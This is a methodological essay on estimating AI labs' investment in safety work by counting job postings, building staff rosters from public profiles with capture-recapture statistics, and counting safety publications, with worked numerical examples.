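An investigator can count new listings each month as well as the ones open on a given day, because the number open depends partly on how long jobs take to fill. A lab that posts ten safety roles a month and fills each in two months will have about 20 open at any time. Axios reports that roles now take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic. With that delay, the same lab would have about 25 open while still posting ten a month.

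Labs also hire people without advertising. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) used a US government survey of about 16,000 workplaces a month and found that 42% of hires took place at workplaces that had reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month, partly because employers opened and filled some jobs between surveys. The 2009 version of the paper estimated that more than one in six hires involved no vacancy at all. The survey counts recruiting by word of mouth as a vacancy, so the fraction of hires without a public advertisement is probably higher.

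A lab can hire safety researchers through referrals or fellowships, transfer its own staff, or buy a small company for its researchers, all without posting a job. Anthropic, for example, recruits several groups of research fellows a year through a rolling application. The fellows do safety research without necessarily joining the permanent staff, and if Anthropic later hires some of them, it may never advertise those jobs. A lab that relied more on these routes would have fewer safety listings even if its safety team grew faster.

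### How well postings predict hiring

Even so, postings follow hiring fairly well on a large scale. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) compared Indeed listings with official vacancy counts and found that the two moved closely together in most countries studied, though one posting did not necessarily equal one opening. The evidence for individual companies is more relevant here. *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?* (Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues, 2019) found that changes in a company's number of postings were associated with changes in its later performance, and that companies whose postings increased tended to have faster employee growth over the following year.

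Those results concern whole companies. Errors that average out over thousands of listings can easily dominate the count for a safety team with a dozen openings.

The link with performance was also stronger when the postings probably represented growth rather than replacement. If ten people leave a safety team of 40 and the lab advertises all ten jobs, safety postings jump as the team shrinks by a quarter. A rise in postings after a run of resignations is poor evidence that a lab is investing more in safety.

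Davis and colleagues' results suggest that there is no standard ratio for converting job postings into hires. Workplaces with fewer than 50 employees made about 1.6 hires a month for each vacancy, and those with more than 1,000 made 0.7. Fast-growing workplaces also filled their jobs several times faster than stable ones. The data are from 2001 to 2006 and cover the whole economy, so the exact ratios don't apply to AI labs. But a lab that has grown from 500 people to 5,000 may well get a different number of hires from the same 20 listings.

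### What a fall in safety postings supports

A large fall in new safety postings, excluding duplicates and standing listings, is reasonable evidence that a lab plans to hire fewer safety staff from outside, but weaker evidence that the team will shrink.

Job postings can fall well before staff numbers do. At the 15% annual attrition rate used as an example earlier, a team of 40 that stopped hiring would take about 16 months to shrink to 32, so postings could give more than a year's warning of that kind of cut. They would give little or no warning if the lab dismissed safety staff or moved them to product work, and old listings might stay online for weeks afterward.

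An investigator should next check whether postings for the lab's other research roles fell just as steeply. If they did, the lab may have slowed all its hiring, which could shrink the safety staff without reducing their share of the lab's researchers. If only safety postings fell, the lab has either changed its plans for safety or finished hiring for it.

Safety listings may disappear because the lab filled the roles or because it dropped them. Finding out which happened is more useful than making the count more precise, since the two explanations lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 12 safety listings disappear over a summer and no new ones replace them. If 11 people with matching jobs join the team by the end of the year, the listings disappeared because recruitment went well. If only two join, the lab probably gave up on most of the hires it had planned.

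New hires appear in public profiles, team announcements and the author lists of papers. Some people take months to update a profile, so it is worth waiting about half a year before deciding that a role went unfilled. Applicants can sometimes say whether the lab hired someone else or canceled the search. The dates when listings disappeared also help a little, because filled jobs usually close one by one, while a freeze may remove many on the same day. A website redesign may also remove many at once, but those jobs should soon return under new numbers.

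In job postings, the strongest evidence of a cut is a safety role that a lab advertised for months, took down and never filled. The lab may have failed to find a good enough candidate, but it would probably advertise again if it still wanted to fill the role.

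## Counting safety staff from public profiles

An investigator can count a lab's safety staff by compiling a roster of people who appear to work on safety there, with the month each arrived or left. This helps because job postings reveal little about the people a lab already employs. The information is mostly public, since researchers sign their papers and many technology workers have LinkedIn profiles. Deciding whom to include is harder. Published figures for OpenAI's safety staff range from about 15 to about 200, and most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of who works on safety.

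### Building the roster

An outside observer can search LinkedIn for current employees of the lab whose titles or job descriptions mention alignment, interpretability, safeguards or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Team pages and research blogs add more names. Author lists on safety papers help identify researchers whose profiles say only "member of technical staff". Labs also publish system cards describing how they tested most of their major models, and the credits in some of these name engineers and testers who rarely write papers.

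The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good starting point for search terms. OpenAI's answer gives no staff numbers, but it lists eight safety subteams and projects, including "Safety oversight & control" and "Faithfulness & anti-scheming". The survey's instructions are to count each person once, by primary team, and a roster should follow the same rule.

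LinkedIn's terms forbid automated copying of profiles, so an investigator has to build the roster by hand, which is feasible for a team of a hundred or so. For each person, the roster should give the stated title and team, the source, the date of the search, and the months when the job began and ended. A name on a paper shows only that someone worked on it, perhaps a year earlier, so the investigator needs other evidence that the person is still at the lab. Publishing totals is better than publishing names, because some entries will be wrong.

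Many jobs are hard to classify, even with a written definition of safety work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that wants to build "safer, more capable base models", which is partly a capabilities goal. OpenAI has also advertised for a safety program manager to track safety reviews and coordinate launches. That person would do no research, but a dangerous model might reach the public if nobody did the job. Counting staff under both a narrow and a broad definition shows how much these decisions change the total.

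| Main job | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment or interpretability research | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Building filters against misuse | No | Yes |
| Managing safety reviews | No | Yes |
| Writing the rules for a model's behavior | No | Yes |
| Public relations about safety | No | No |

To calculate the share of staff who work on safety, the investigator also needs a staff total from the same kind of source. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 work on safety, and a LinkedIn search finds 60% of each group. The search finds 60 safety staff out of 3,000 employees, or 2%, which is the true share. Dividing the same 60 by a staff total of 5,000 from a news report gives 1.2%.

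Totals in the press also go out of date. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*, an organization chart for the news site The Information, put the company's headcount at roughly 4,500 in late March, and Palazzolo (2026) gave the same number in the July update. But Evans (2026), in *22 March 2026*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year. Steady hiring at that pace would have brought the company to about 5,900 by mid-July. If 200 employees worked on safety, they would make up 4.4% of the old total and 3.4% of the new one. An investigator who used the old total would miss that safety's share of staff had fallen by almost a quarter.

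### Two published counts and why they differ

*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of Olson's March 2026 column, gives Olson's totals as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety role. Mentat also mentions reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but does not make clear whether Olson used those figures. If Olson did, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have about 170 between them.

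Stephen McAleese, who first estimated the size of the AI safety field in 2022, reached much lower numbers in a September 2025 update. McAleese put technical safety staff at about 30 FTEs for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 40 for Anthropic. These figures were intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's research.

McAleese's figures for three labs add up to 85 people, less than a quarter of Olson's total for four. The fourth lab, xAI, can't explain the difference, because it reported only three safety engineers and one person on product safety in a mid-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Growth can't plausibly explain it either, since the teams would have had to more than quadruple in six months.

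Readers soon challenged McAleese's figures. One was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked about the criteria. McAleese replied that the count covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, but conceded that it left out staff who worked on safety only some of the time and might be too low because both labs had grown quickly. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. A third noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upward, and suggested that the current total for the whole field might also need to rise by 50% to 100%. Doubling the figure for the three labs would still give only 170.

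Different definitions are the most likely explanation for most of the gap, and OpenAI is an example of how large their effect can be. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports Zico Kolter's evidence in Elon Musk's court case against the company. Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. The groups he described include the safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations; the preparedness and alignment teams; investigators; and the model policy team, which writes the rules for how models should behave. McAleese's definition would leave out many of these people.

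In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's much narrower count, in which the number of staff working on the risks of artificial general intelligence fell from about 30 to about 16. McAleese's count of 15 is close to the lower number and probably covers similar researchers. Only the fall from 30 to 16 compares two counts under one definition, so putting all these figures in date order would misleadingly suggest that OpenAI's safety staff halved by 2024, held steady in 2025 and then grew thirteenfold.

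A lab's own answers can also wrongly suggest that it cut safety staff. In mid-2025 Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that information about its safety teams was confidential. Later that year it reported 20 to 30 technical staff, including its post-training team. In the 2026 survey, it reported "10+" at a single Safety Center, which works on product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Z.ai may have stopped counting the post-training team, so the lower figure doesn't establish that it halved its safety staff.

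### Estimating who is missing

Even a careful search will miss some people. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what fraction of a second catch has marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of names.

Suppose LinkedIn yields 60 safety staff, the author lists of safety papers yield 45, and 27 people are on both lists. The roster then has 60 + 45 − 27 = 78 names. Of the 45 authors, 27 also turned up on LinkedIn, which is 60%. If LinkedIn finds 60% of the whole team too, its 60 names imply a team of about 100. The usual formula makes a small correction for bias:

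N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated size of the team. In the example, N = 61 × 46/28 − 1, or about 99, so about 21 people are on neither list. There is also a formula for the variance:

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

The variance of the estimate is about 73, and its square root, the standard error, is about 8.6. A 95% range for the size of the team is therefore roughly 82 to 116.

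That range accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful at an AI lab. Published researchers often want others to find them, while people who investigate misuse may publish nothing and keep their profiles vague.

For example, suppose a team has 75 researchers and 60 engineers and investigators. A LinkedIn search finds 45 of the researchers and 15 of the others. The papers name 45 of the researchers and none of the others, and 27 researchers are on both lists. These are the same totals as before, so the formula again gives 99, but the true size is 135. Applied to the researchers alone, the formula correctly gives 75. No second list covers the others, so an outside observer can report only that the team has about 75 researchers and at least 15 other staff.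 Credits in system cards might supply a second list for them.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If well-known researchers rely on their personal websites and neglect LinkedIn, fewer people will be on both lists.

Clerical errors also change the estimate. If the investigator fails to match five people who appear on both lists, perhaps because they publish under a different first name, the overlap drops from 27 to 22 and the estimate rises from 99 to 121. If ten of the 45 authors are really university collaborators and none of the ten is on the LinkedIn list, the correct estimate is 77. People who join or leave between the dates of the two lists also distort the result, so the lists should cover the same few months.

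The most likely kind of dependence between the lists makes the estimate too low. If the lists have no other problems, it is safer to treat 99 as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

### Gaps and delays in profile data

Companies that sell workforce statistics compile them largely from online profiles, and their figures for a single employer can be badly wrong. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists 464 employees in December 2025, about a tenth of the number Palazzolo and colleagues reported three months later. It also gives an average salary of $75,500, which is implausibly low for OpenAI, and shows the workforce shrinking by 14.7% in 2024, when OpenAI was growing fast. The page probably covers only people whom Revelio matched to "OpenAI OpCo", the name of a legal entity.

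Professional networks generally cover software and research jobs better than manual ones, but they may still cover a particular team poorly, so it is better to measure coverage at the lab itself. In the example above, 27 of 45 known authors were found on LinkedIn, so its coverage of people who publish is about 60%. Its coverage of staff who don't publish is probably lower.

Some of the missing people have no profile, and others hide their employer or name a parent company. A Google DeepMind researcher who lists only "Google" is easy to overlook among the company's thousands of engineers. Searching LinkedIn for the names of known authors will find some of these people, but it makes the LinkedIn list depend on the author list. The investigator should therefore do the capture-recapture calculation before running these searches.

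People also update their profiles late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses that kept some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months. Someone waiting out a noncompete has no new job to announce and may leave the old one on their profile.

Profile counts are slow to reveal a hiring freeze because people update their profiles late. While a team's size is stable, late updates from people who join and people who leave roughly cancel out. Suppose 20 people join a team of 100 each year, 20 leave, and everyone updates their profile six months late. The profiles omit ten newcomers and still include ten people who have left, so the count is correct. If the lab then stops hiring, the team will be down to 90 after six months, but the profiles will still show 100.

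Moves within a lab are easy to miss because the employer stays the same. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness, became an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Candela announced the move and updated LinkedIn, but a less prominent employee might leave a safety title on their profile for months after starting other work.

### Relabeled jobs and work outside the team

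Renaming departments can also distort a roster. Suppose a lab has a safety team of 50 and moves 15 policy staff and ten spam investigators into a new "safety" department. A count of safety titles would rise from 50 to 75 even if all 25 kept doing the same work. Labs rename departments for many reasons, so this can happen without any intent to mislead.

Marketing Brew reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have been hiring people to shape how the public sees AI safety and responsible deployment. These public relations employees could truthfully put "AI safety" in their profile headlines, which would make safety staff even harder to count.

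Each new person on the roster may have joined the company, moved from another job inside it, or received a new title for the same work. Only the first two add people to safety work, so the roster should record which happened in each case. Old copies of profiles and team pages help to tell a real move from a new title.

Reorganizations disrupt any count based on team names. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI placed its safety teams under two leaders, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese. The Next Web then reported that Heidecke was leaving as the company merged safety into research. Tracking people and their duties instead of departments lets researchers continue a roster through such a change without starting again.

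Some safety work also happens outside the safety teams. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research of the dissolved Superalignment and AGI readiness teams. If 20 engineers each spend a quarter of their time on safety, they amount to five full-time safety staff, but their profiles probably won't mention that work.

Papers reveal some of the safety work done outside a lab's safety team. The investigator can keep a separate list of people who wrote a safety paper in the past year but belong to another team. If a lab breaks up its safety team and the former members keep writing safety papers, they will move to this list. If they stop, the lab has probably given them other work, but papers appear too late to confirm this quickly.

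### When AI agents do the research

Staff numbers have always been a rough measure of effort, and they are becoming rougher as AI agents take over more of the research. OpenAI's list of safety subteams and projects in the 2026 survey includes "Automating Alignment". If agents let each safety researcher do twice as much as before, a team that shrinks from 40 people to 30 could do the work of 60. That would still be an absolute cut in people, but it would be wrong to infer that less safety research was getting done.

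Agents also speed up the rest of the lab, perhaps more than they speed up safety work. Suppose a lab has 40 safety researchers and 400 capabilities researchers, so safety has 9.1% of the researchers. If agents raise each safety researcher's output by 50% and double each capabilities researcher's, the two groups do the work of 60 and 800 people. Safety's share of the work falls to 7%, even though its share of researchers hasn't changed.

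Agents may help safety research less than other research, but this is uncertain. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed to a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that is typical of other models, safety's share of the research would decline even if its share of staff stayed the same, and headcounts would miss the decline.

Agents need compute to run, so a team's compute budget increasingly determines how much work it can do. This makes figures like Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of R&D compute more useful relative to headcounts. But people still have to choose which questions to study and check what the agents produce. If 30 people supervise ten times as much research as before, they will probably check each result less carefully. Headcount is therefore still a useful rough measure of how much human attention safety work gets.

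### Following one count over time

As with compute estimates, a consistent error in a roster matters little for judging whether a team has shrunk. If a search always finds 60% of the staff, a team that falls from 100 people to 80 will appear to fall from 60 to 48, which is also a 20% drop.

McAleese's survey can't show how safety staffing has changed at individual labs, because it applies each organization's current size to every year since its founding. On that assumption, Google DeepMind has had 30 technical safety staff since 2010. This simplification may be tolerable in a rough estimate of the whole field's growth.

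The best method compares two saved counts made in the same month of successive years, using the same searches and rules. Reconstructing last year's team from today's profiles is riskier because nearly everyone who joined last year has updated their profile by now, while many of this year's newcomers have not. If people update their profiles more slowly after joining than after leaving, a stable team will seem to have shrunk.

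The coverage check also needs repeating, because a change in coverage can look like a cut. Suppose the number of profiles falls from 60 to 48. If a LinkedIn search still finds 60% of known authors, the team has probably shrunk by about a fifth. If it now finds only 48% of them, the team may still have 100 people, some of whom have hidden their profiles to avoid recruiters.

Tracking named people from one year to the next is more precise and reliable than comparing two capture-recapture estimates. If each year's estimate has a standard error of about 8.6, the difference between them has a standard error of about 12, so a fall from 99 to 80 could easily be chance. With named people, if 24 of the 78 on last year's roster have left safety work and the same searches find only eight new ones, the roster is down to 62. The investigator can then check each of the 24 exits.

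For the same reason, a second count by Olson in March 2027, using the same definition and the same four labs, would be better evidence of the labs' priorities than the original 3.4%.

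## Measuring safety publications

Papers are easier to count than people, because each one has a date and a list of authors and usually stays online. But a lab can employ safety staff without publishing their research. The Future of Life Institute found no papers by Z.ai on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, though the lab had reported at least ten safety staff.

### Collecting the papers

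Labs release safety research in several places. Most formal papers go to arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post work before or instead of publishing it in a journal. Shorter pieces appear on the labs' research blogs, and Anthropic has a separate blog for alignment. The results of dangerous-capability tests often appear only in system cards. An investigator who searches just one of these places will see a false decline if the lab moves its work to another. System cards are best listed separately, because one card may hold the results of 20 experiments and so isn't comparable to a paper.

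Delaney and colleagues' study of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind illustrates how easily a search can miss papers. They looked through the companies' websites for safety papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They also wrote a program to search arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They read each paper's title and abstract, and the rest if they were unsure, then assigned the paper to the one category that fit best.

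An early version of the study by Delaney and colleagues reported 61 papers in eight categories. On September 25, 2024, they finished a corrected version with 80 papers in nine categories, because an error in their code had excluded some relevant arXiv papers. Both figures still circulate, so a reader who sees both might think the labs' output had grown by almost a third.

After work on human feedback, the largest categories were interpretability (19 papers), robustness, which means keeping models reliable on unusual inputs (10), and tests for dangerous capabilities (9). Five smaller categories had 11 papers in total. The labs had published nothing in two further categories, the risks of many AI systems interacting and ways to control a model that might be misaligned.

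These figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, staff at all three labs were mentoring outside researchers on AI control. An investigator who kept using search terms from 2022 would miss work on newer subjects and might conclude that safety research had declined.

Even the corrected list had gaps. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the study had missed about half of the lab's interpretability work from the period. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website. The study included some short research updates from Anthropic, because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered just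 as good.

Delaney declined to add the missing papers because correcting the count for one company would make the comparison between companies less consistent. That was reasonable, but the gaps still make it unwise to rank the labs by these totals. The gaps would matter less for tracking one lab over time, as long as the search missed about the same fraction of its papers every year.

Work that appears in several forms, such as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper, should be counted once, on the date of the first public version. Matching titles will not catch every duplicate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), an analysis of papers at three large machine learning conferences, notes that the titles of 45 papers at one of them changed significantly between the first and final versions. Comparing authors and abstracts as well should catch most of these.

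### Deciding which papers are about safety

The investigator should apply the definition chosen at the start to each paper's title and abstract, and read further when these are unclear. A keyword search can narrow down a large collection, but it is too crude for deciding which papers count as safety publications, because words like "control" and "alignment" have several technical meanings unrelated to AI safety.

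A common solution is to filter papers first by keyword and then with a language model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started with 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then screened each matching paper for relevance, with reasons, which left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that were about safety, so a paper with six safety and two ethics keywords would score 0.75. By this measure, 9.5% of the papers mixed the two fields.

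An investigator could build a similar score for safety and capabilities. More papers from AI labs would probably mix the two, so the investigator should report totals with and without the mixed papers, as with doubtful job postings.

Two raters should classify the papers independently, without seeing the dates or the names of the labs, so that neither can favor the trend they expect. One rater can be a language model, but the same version, with the same instructions, should classify every year's papers. A newer version might classify the same papers differently, and the difference would look like a change at the lab.

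The percentage of papers on which the raters agree can overstate how well they agree on which papers are about safety, because most papers obviously are not. Suppose two raters classify 200 papers. They agree that 22 are about safety and that 162 are not, and each marks as safety eight papers that the other rejects. They agree on 92% of all the papers, but on only 22 of the 38 (58%) that at least one of them marked as safety.

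Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater had labeled the same number of papers at random. Each rater marked 15% of the papers as safety, so p_e = 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 and κ = (0.92 − 0.745)/0.255 ≈ 0.69, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a kappa of 0.69, the raters should discuss the 16 disputed papers and write down a rule for each kind of dispute. They could also publish a range of 22 to 38 safety papers.

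### Papers with authors from several institutions

Lab researchers often write papers with people at universities, so a lab's total can more than double depending on how these papers are counted. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 through mid-2026, and found that 2,328 were about safety. Google DeepMind led 42 of these, but 107 had at least one Google DeepMind author.

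Fractional counting is a compromise that credits a lab according to its share of a paper's authors, so a lab with two of ten authors gets credit for a fifth of the paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare companies with universities. It drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 through March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

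The adjustment reduced the number of safety and reliability papers from 383 to 255 for the companies and from 795 to 438 for the universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' adjusted output and 12% of the universities'. The definition covered privacy, bias and government policy as well as alignment, so these shares are not comparable with counts of research on extreme risks. They also combine five years and five companies, so they cannot show whether any one lab cut back.

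Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' research was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release, while work on bias had declined. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. A lab's total number of safety papers can therefore hold steady while one kind of safety research almost disappears, which is a good reason to count each subject separately.

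Two details of the study could mislead anyone who reuses its data. OpenAlex, the research database that supplied most of the papers, contained none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to add them from Anthropic's website. The row for "all" generative AI papers in their main table leaves out the safety papers. Adding the companies' 383 safety papers to the 2,157 in that row gives a total of 2,540, so the safety share before adjustment is 15%, not the 18% that results from dividing 383 by 2,157.

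The number of papers a lab led is usually the most informative count for judging whether its safety team has shrunk, because lead authors tend to do most of the work. It also helps to record how many papers the lab joined and the total. If a lab leads 12 papers and joins four others in one year, then leads six and joins ten the next, the total is 16 both times. The drop from 12 to six might mean that the lab has fewer people to run its own projects.

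### Counts and shares

The number of safety papers and their share of everything a lab publishes can move in opposite directions. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the January 2026 online analysis mentioned earlier, measures the share. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model read the titles and estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to each lab's share over time.

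Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author called Anthropic's decline "very robust", but acknowledged that its capabilities staff might have become more vocal. Another likely cause is that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on its alignment blog, which the analysis did not cover. If a lab publishes 20 posts a year, 10 of them about safety, and moves five of those to a different blog, safety's share of the main blog falls from 50% to 33%.

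The Future of Life Institute published a newer count in July 2026. It covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused models, and leaves out model cards and papers about hallucinations.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

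For two of the three labs, this count shows the opposite trend from the analysis of shares. Anthropic's safety papers almost tripled from 2023 to 2025, while safety's share of its blog posts fell. Google DeepMind's safety papers declined over the same period, but their share of its output rose slightly.

The count's standard for inclusion may have changed partway through 2025, because Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, compiled the entries up to July 2025 and the institute's staff added the later ones. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, an early version of the data, Stein-Perlman warned that the choice of papers was somewhat inconsistent and that the list mostly ignored work with outside researchers. The count also gives a minor result the same weight as a major advance. Stein-Perlman had hoped to have safety researchers score the papers for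 quality but gave up, mainly because scorers seemed hard to find.

The share of a lab's publications that are about safety is hard to interpret because labs keep much of their capabilities research secret. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year, including 20 on safety. It then withholds 40 of the other 80 to keep the results from rivals, and cuts its safety research so that it publishes only 15 safety papers. Safety's share rises from 20% to about 27%, even though the number of safety papers has fallen by a quarter.

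Dividing a lab's safety paper count by the whole field's is even less useful, because the field is growing so fast. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 370 safety papers at the three conferences in 2024 and 744 in 2025. A lab with ten papers each year would have seen its share drop from 2.7% to 1.3%. Part of the growth comes from the conferences themselves getting larger. NeurIPS, one of the largest, had 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, by the count in *Whose Safety?* (2026).

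### How little a small count proves

Most labs publish so few safety papers that chance alone causes large swings. If papers appear independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ papers per period, the probability of exactly k papers is:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

A team that averages 12 papers a year will publish six or fewer in about 5% of years, even if nothing about the team has changed. If it averages three papers a quarter, it will publish one or none in about 20% of quarters. An investigator who checks every quarter therefore has about a 59% chance of seeing at least one such quarter in a year.

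A real cut can also go unnoticed. If the team's average fell from 12 papers a year to six, it would still publish seven or more in about 39% of years. An investigator who looked for a count of six or fewer as the sign of a cut would miss it in those years.

Papers also tend to arrive in groups, because researchers finish them for the same conference deadline or split one project into several papers. This makes the yearly count vary more. If a lab averaging 12 papers a year always published them in pairs, the chance of six or fewer in a year would be about 15% instead of 5%.

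The same reasoning applies to the Future of Life Institute's count, in which OpenAI published 12 papers in 2024 and nine in 2025. If OpenAI's publication rate had not changed, each of the 21 papers would have been equally likely to appear in either year, and there would have been about a 33% chance of nine or fewer appearing in 2025. The fall is therefore very weak evidence of a decline. Google DeepMind's fall from 13 papers in 2023 to nine in 2025 is only slightly stronger evidence, because a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 26% of the time, and its seven papers in the first five months of 2026 do not suggest that the fall continued. A rise at least as large as Anthropic's, from 11 to 20, would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

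The same percentage drop is stronger evidence when the counts are larger. For a lab that averages 40 papers a year, chance alone would produce 30 or fewer in about 6% of years, so a decline of a quarter is roughly as hard to attribute to luck as a decline of half is for the smaller team. Combining two or three years of data also makes the counts larger, but it delays the answer.

### Why output changes when investment does not

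A drop in safety publications too large to be chance may still be unrelated to staff or compute. The lab may have become more secretive. Delaney and colleagues note that a safety method may also make models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Publishing some defenses could help attackers get around them, and some researchers may not want to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers of all kinds from 2023 to 2024, and cite a report that the lab was holding back research for competitive reasons.

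The topics of the missing papers can help identify the cause of the decline. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, according to Delaney and colleagues, while some work on defending models against attack is not. If only the papers on defenses disappear, secrecy is a likely explanation. If a lab's interpretability papers disappear while its rivals keep publishing theirs, secrecy is less likely. If the lab's output of capabilities papers falls just as steeply, it has probably changed its publication policy for everyone.

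Slower legal or management review causes a temporary gap in publications rather than a lasting decline. Suppose a team produces three papers a quarter and the lab introduces a review that takes three months. One quarter will have no papers, and the next will have three again. An investigator should therefore wait at least two quarters before treating a sudden gap as a decline.

Some safety work produces few papers even when it is going well. Labs rely on filters to stop misuse of their products, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering among the 9,439 they collected. A researcher who moves from studying such filters to building them might stop publishing without leaving safety work. A team that used to publish its dangerous-capability tests as papers might start putting them in system cards, which neither Strauss and colleagues nor the Future of Life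 Institute counts.

Paper counts can also fall because projects get bigger. A team of 30 might publish 12 papers with five authors each in one year and six papers with ten authors each in the next. The number of papers halves, but the number of author credits is 60 in both years. Author credits are at best a rough measure of effort, since some authors contribute a year of work and others a few comments.

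Outside fellows can keep the number of papers up while the permanent staff shrinks. Anthropic funds and supervises its fellows for four months at a time, and staff at all three labs mentor researchers through MATS, a training program in AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organization.

If a lab's safety staff falls from 40 to 30 while it takes on 20 fellows, the number of papers with a lab employee among the authors might not change. Papers led by fellows should therefore have their own column. Ignoring the fellows would be wrong, because the lab spends money and its researchers' time on them, but they are temporary, and most of them have no role in testing the lab's unreleased models or deciding when to launch them.

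### When papers outlast the team

Recent papers are weak evidence that a team is still intact, because papers are published some time after the work is done. OpenAI's Superalignment team published research in December 2023, about five months before the company dissolved the team.

In a simple model, a team starts one paper a month and publishes each one nine months later. On January 1, the lab moves half the team to other work, after which the team starts one paper every two months. The full team had already started the papers that appear from January through September, so the team still publishes about 10.5 papers that year, on average, compared with 12 the year before. That drop could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The average doesn't fall to six until the second year, so the annual count might not reveal the cut until almost two years after it happened.

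A lab may publish more safety papers at first after cutting its safety team, because researchers who expect to change jobs often hurry to finish their current work. Others finish their papers after they leave and may still list the lab where they did the research. A burst of papers soon after a reorganization is therefore poor evidence that the team survived it.

The experiments in a paper sometimes show when the work was done. If a paper from December includes tests of a model the lab released in October, somebody was working on the paper in the last few months. If the tests cover only models from the year before, the experiments may be just as old. Public code can also help, since repositories usually record the date of each change.

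### Counting active authors

Counting the people who write safety papers is useful because papers vary in size and can come out after a team is gone. An investigator can list everyone at the lab who helped write a safety paper in the past 12 months, leaving out university collaborators and fellows. The investigator can then check each name against the current staff roster, because some of these people will have left or moved to other work.

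For example, a lab's output might look stable, with 12 safety papers one year and 11 the next. If 40 of its employees wrote the first set and only 22 wrote the second, the lab may be relying more on outside collaborators or fellows. If eight of the 22 have since left, only 14 recent authors remain at the lab. AI agents make it more useful to count employee authors, because agents may let a smaller group publish as many papers as before.

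One large paper can distort the author count, since some lab papers list dozens of people, including some from other departments who helped briefly. Counting only first authors, or people with at least two safety papers in the period, reduces this problem but also excludes some newcomers and engineers, so the investigator should apply the same rule every year.

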